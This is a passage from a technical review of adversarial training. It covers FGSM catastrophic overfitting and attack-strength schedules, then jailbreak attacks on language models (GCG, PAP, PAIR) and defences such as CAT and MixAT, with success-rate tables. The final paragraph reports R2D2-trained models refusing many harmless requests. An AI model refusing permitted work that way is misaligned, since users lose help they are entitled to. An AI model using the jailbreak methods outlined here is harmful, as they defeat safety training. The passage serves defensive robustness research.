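A single step is enough when the loss is close to linear inside the perturbation budget. To make this exact, let γ be the largest error of the straight-line prediction anywhere in the budget, the quantity that the LLR penalty targets, and let g be the image gradient. No perturbation can raise the loss above ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ, and the loss at the FGSM point is at least ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − γ. Therefore

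$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\;-\;\ell(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}})\;\le\;2\gamma .$$

In the earlier one-pixel example, where moving the pixel by d changes the loss by d − 8d², γ is 0.32 at a budget of 0.2 and 0.02 at a budget of 0.05. FGSM falls 0.15 short of the maximum loss at the larger budget and reaches it at the smaller one. For a loss with fixed curvature, γ grows with the square of the budget, so a budget four times as large allows an error 16 times as large. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where plain FGSM training matched PGD training at 2/255 and collapsed at 8/255.

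The bound applies to the network at one point in training, but the network keeps changing. The loss must therefore stay nearly linear throughout the run, which FGSM training does not ensure.

### Why training does not correct the failure

A network can lower its training loss by becoming robust or by making the attack ineffective, which is the degenerate minimum that Tramèr's group described. The second outcome develops as follows:

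1. The attack picks one perturbed point for each image, and the weight update lowers the loss there. The loss elsewhere in the budget has no influence on the update.
2. Some updates change the image gradients so that FGSM's step lands where the loss is already low.
3. The training loss falls, just as it would if the network had become more robust. Gradient descent has no way to tell the two cases apart.
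4. The perturbed images are now about as easy as clean ones, so further training mostly improves clean accuracy.
5. Returning to the robust weights would barely change the training loss, so the gradient hardly pushes the network back.

A theoretical result by Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) has the same limitation. They proved that adversarial training can converge to a network with a nearly optimal "surrogate loss", which is the loss under the attack used in training. If that attack misses the worst perturbations, the network can have a low surrogate loss and still be vulnerable to them.

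Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli define catastrophic overfitting by comparing the training attack with a stronger one, so their definition covers the failures of both one-step DeepFool and FGSM.

The jump in FGSM accuracy can alert a person watching the run, but only after the network has lost its robustness to multi-step attacks, and the weight updates do not use this signal.

Pan gives an example of how a change to a network's last layer could hide its weaknesses without altering any answer on clean images. Suppose the change widens the gap m between the score of the correct class and the next highest score. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.0067 for a gap of 5 and 0.000045 for a gap of 10. The loss becomes almost flat, and Pan argues that attacks with few steps stall there while longer ones still find the decision boundary.

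This argument is incomplete. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so they take full-sized steps until the gradient rounds to zero. Pan's runs also used label smoothing, so the training loss would rise rather than stay flat once the gap became too wide.

### How strong the attack must be, and when

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measured how close an attack comes to finishing its search. Their measure, FOSC, is computed at the perturbed image x′, where the gradient is g′:

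$$c(x')=\varepsilon\,\|g'\|_1-(x'-x)^{\top}g'$$

FOSC is the largest further rise in the loss that a linear approximation at x′ predicts within the budget. It is zero if the gradient is zero, or if every pixel value has already moved as far as the budget allows in the direction of the gradient's sign. In the one-pixel example with a budget of 0.2, FOSC is 0.88 at the FGSM point and 0 at the peak of the loss.

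The group trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 120 epochs with PGD-10. FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so the attack was closest to converging early in training. This agrees with the high gradient alignment of untrained networks. However, FOSC also increases with gradient length, so longer gradients could explain part of the later rise.

A network trained with FGSM for the first 20 epochs and PGD afterwards was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. With a step size of ε/6, increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 40 hardly changed robustness, because ten steps were already nearly enough to get from one side of the perturbation budget to the other.

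Their full method sets a FOSC limit that falls steadily from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 epochs. PGD stops working on an image once its FOSC is below the limit, which is 0.25 at epoch 50. The table compares this with PGD-10 training and with a schedule that gradually adds PGD steps. C&W is a 30-step attack with a different loss:

| Training method | Small network, clean | PGD-20 | C&W | Wide network, clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
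|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 (small), Mądry's PGD (wide) | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Increasing number of steps | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Falling FOSC limit | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

The FOSC schedule gained 2.4 to 2.9 points under PGD-20 but less than a point under C&W, so its advantage is small against an attack unlike the one used in training. The wide-network comparison uses Mądry's published figures, which robust overfitting had probably lowered. The gain also shrank at a budget of 2/255, where the search for adversarial examples is easier.

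Wang and colleagues also proved a limit on how well training can converge if every training example has a FOSC of at most δ:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|_2^2\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\delta}{\mu}$$

The left side is the average squared gradient of the true worst-case loss over T updates. The first term on the right shrinks with longer training, but the second does not. The second term doubles if δ doubles and grows with the square of L_θx, which bounds how much the weight gradient can change when the image changes. This sensitivity is the size of the mixed Hessian, which rises sharply in a collapse.

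The proof assumes that the loss curves downwards everywhere within the perturbation budget, with μ measuring how strongly. Mehouachi and Jabari assumed the opposite for their attack and found that the loss curved upwards in networks that were still robust. The theorem therefore helps explain why attack errors matter but guarantees little about real networks.

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) also starts with weaker attacks and raises their strength when validation accuracy has not improved for ten epochs. An image counts as correct only if no attack up to the current strength fools the network. This check never uses an attack stronger than the current training attack, so if that attack were one full-sized step, a collapse in robustness to stronger attacks would register as an improvement.

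*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) proposes stopping each PGD attack soon after the network misclassifies the image. As the network becomes more robust, the attack needs more steps, so its strength rises without a fixed schedule. The paper reports better results than both previous schedules. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a survey, says such methods mainly improve accuracy on clean images while preserving robustness.

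Li and colleagues saved the most computation with the schedule described earlier, which combines single-step training and brief spells of PGD, then ends with a few epochs of PGD alone. They reasoned that a network early in training fails against weak and strong attacks alike, so the choice of attack matters little. Besides the CIFAR-10 result with a small network, they tested the schedule in three larger settings. Accuracy is under PGD-50-10 and times are in minutes:

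| Dataset and network | PGD throughout | Single-step with PGD spells | Single-step, then PGD | Time, PGD throughout | Time, single-step then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 54.10% | 51.01% | 55.13% | 998 | 238 |
| CIFAR-100, wide network | 26.60% | 28.61% | 28.88% | 1,014 | 257 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 21.62% | 20.05% | 21.82% | 2,100 | 592 |

The final PGD phase coincided with gains of 4.1 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.3 on CIFAR-100. Part of these gains may come from the smaller budget early in the schedule.

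These schedules all finish with a multi-step attack, so they are evidence for using weak attacks early in training but not throughout. Starting with FGSM is safe only if training switches to PGD before a collapse, or if something else prevents the collapse. Plain FGSM training at 8/255 has collapsed as early as epoch 13.

### Checking with a stronger and independent attack

In Pan's run, accuracy under PGD-3 rose to 86% while the network failed against PGD-10, so anyone monitoring with PGD-3 alone would have concluded that robustness was improving rapidly.

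This PGD-3 attack took steps of 2/255, so it could change a pixel value by at most 6/255, less than the budget of 8/255. The shorter reach is unlikely to be the main reason for the failure, because a step of only 20% of the FGSM length did the most damage in the collapsed network that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli examined. More likely, the first few gradients pointed in useless directions and ten steps were enough to get past them. Pan warns that comparing models with attacks of different strengths can rank them wrongly around a collapse.

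The attack used to monitor robustness has to be clearly stronger than the training attack. Even PGD-10 may not be enough, since one of Pan's networks looked robust to PGD-10 on validation images but did badly under PGD-50 on test images.

A stronger check need not take much computation. PGD-50 on 200 images takes as many passes as the benchmark's PGD-10 check on 1,000 images. With 200 images and a true accuracy of 45%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a 40-point collapse but too large to rank similar methods.

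PGD-50 takes more steps but still follows the network's own gradients, so it is not an independent check. Tramèr's group exposed gradient masking with adversarial examples made on a separate network, which do not depend on those gradients. Square Attack does not depend on them either.

### Cheap attacks on language models

Attacks on language models usually rewrite or extend a harmful request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. Text consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot adjust a word slightly along a gradient, and searching for effective text is slow. GCG, an attack that adds a string of optimised tokens to the request, can need hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for one example.

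Text attacks that need little compute have helped in training before. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) generated altered texts at every training step. Training on randomly sampled changes produced more robust models than the usual practice of creating adversarial texts once and retraining, and was about ten times faster. A search that used more compute improved robustness further on three datasets.

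A common shortcut is to perturb a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, because these can change gradually. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proposes a faster version for text classifiers such as BERT, arguing that PGD on embeddings takes too long to reach satisfactory robustness.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Their method, CAT, trains the model to refuse harmful requests even when an attack has perturbed the embeddings, and also trains it on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. Training took 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG attacks. They concluded that robustness to embedding perturbations can carry over to attacks on real text.

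*MixAT* (2025) tested this more broadly, with seven kinds of attack on each model. Its main measure counts a request as a failure if at least one attack succeeds. The table gives attack success rates on Zephyr-7B, an open model, so lower is better:

| Training attack | Rephrased requests (PAP) | Added tokens (GCG) | At least one of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Embedding perturbations (CAT) | 40.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% |
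| GCG (R2D2) | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| Rephrased requests only | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| Rephrased requests with embedding perturbations (MixAT) | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

Embedding training protected models well against GCG but much less against rephrasing. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, PAIR, another rephrasing attack, succeeded on 70.0% of requests after embedding training and 67.5% without it. Training that perturbed hidden activations in later layers was no more reliable. Two versions on Zephyr-7B had failure rates of 52.5% and 97.5% on the main measure, and the better one had lost much of its general ability. The rates are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 requests per test, so small differences mean little.

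Training on a strong attack can also leave gaps, as the R2D2 row shows. R2D2 trains on one of the most compute-intensive attacks and resists it completely, but rephrased requests still succeed 65% of the time. The range of attacks in training seems to matter as much as their strength. Adding GCG to MixAT's training lowered the failure rate from 15% to 7.5%, but took eight times as much computation.

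Both groups present their methods as extensions of adversarial training on images, and Xhonneux and colleagues use Mądry's min-max objective. This evidence is not enough to support a parallel with catastrophic overfitting. CAT's attack takes ten gradient steps rather than one. *MixAT* attributes the remaining weakness to the fact that most perturbed embeddings match no real text, so the training attack searches a different set of inputs from the one attackers use. In catastrophic overfitting, the training attack searches the right set but stops finding the damaging points in it.

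The success rates also come from finished models. In a collapse, robustness to text attacks would fall during training while robustness to embedding attacks stayed high or rose. Measuring both at regular intervals could show whether this happens.

A different shortcut did appear in language models. A model can lower its training loss on harmful requests by refusing almost everything, and R2D2 often refused harmless ones. Xhonneux and colleagues attributed earlier tests' failure to catch this to their use of the model's chat formatting when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness, which meant they never measured usefulness under the conditions ordinary users would encounter.
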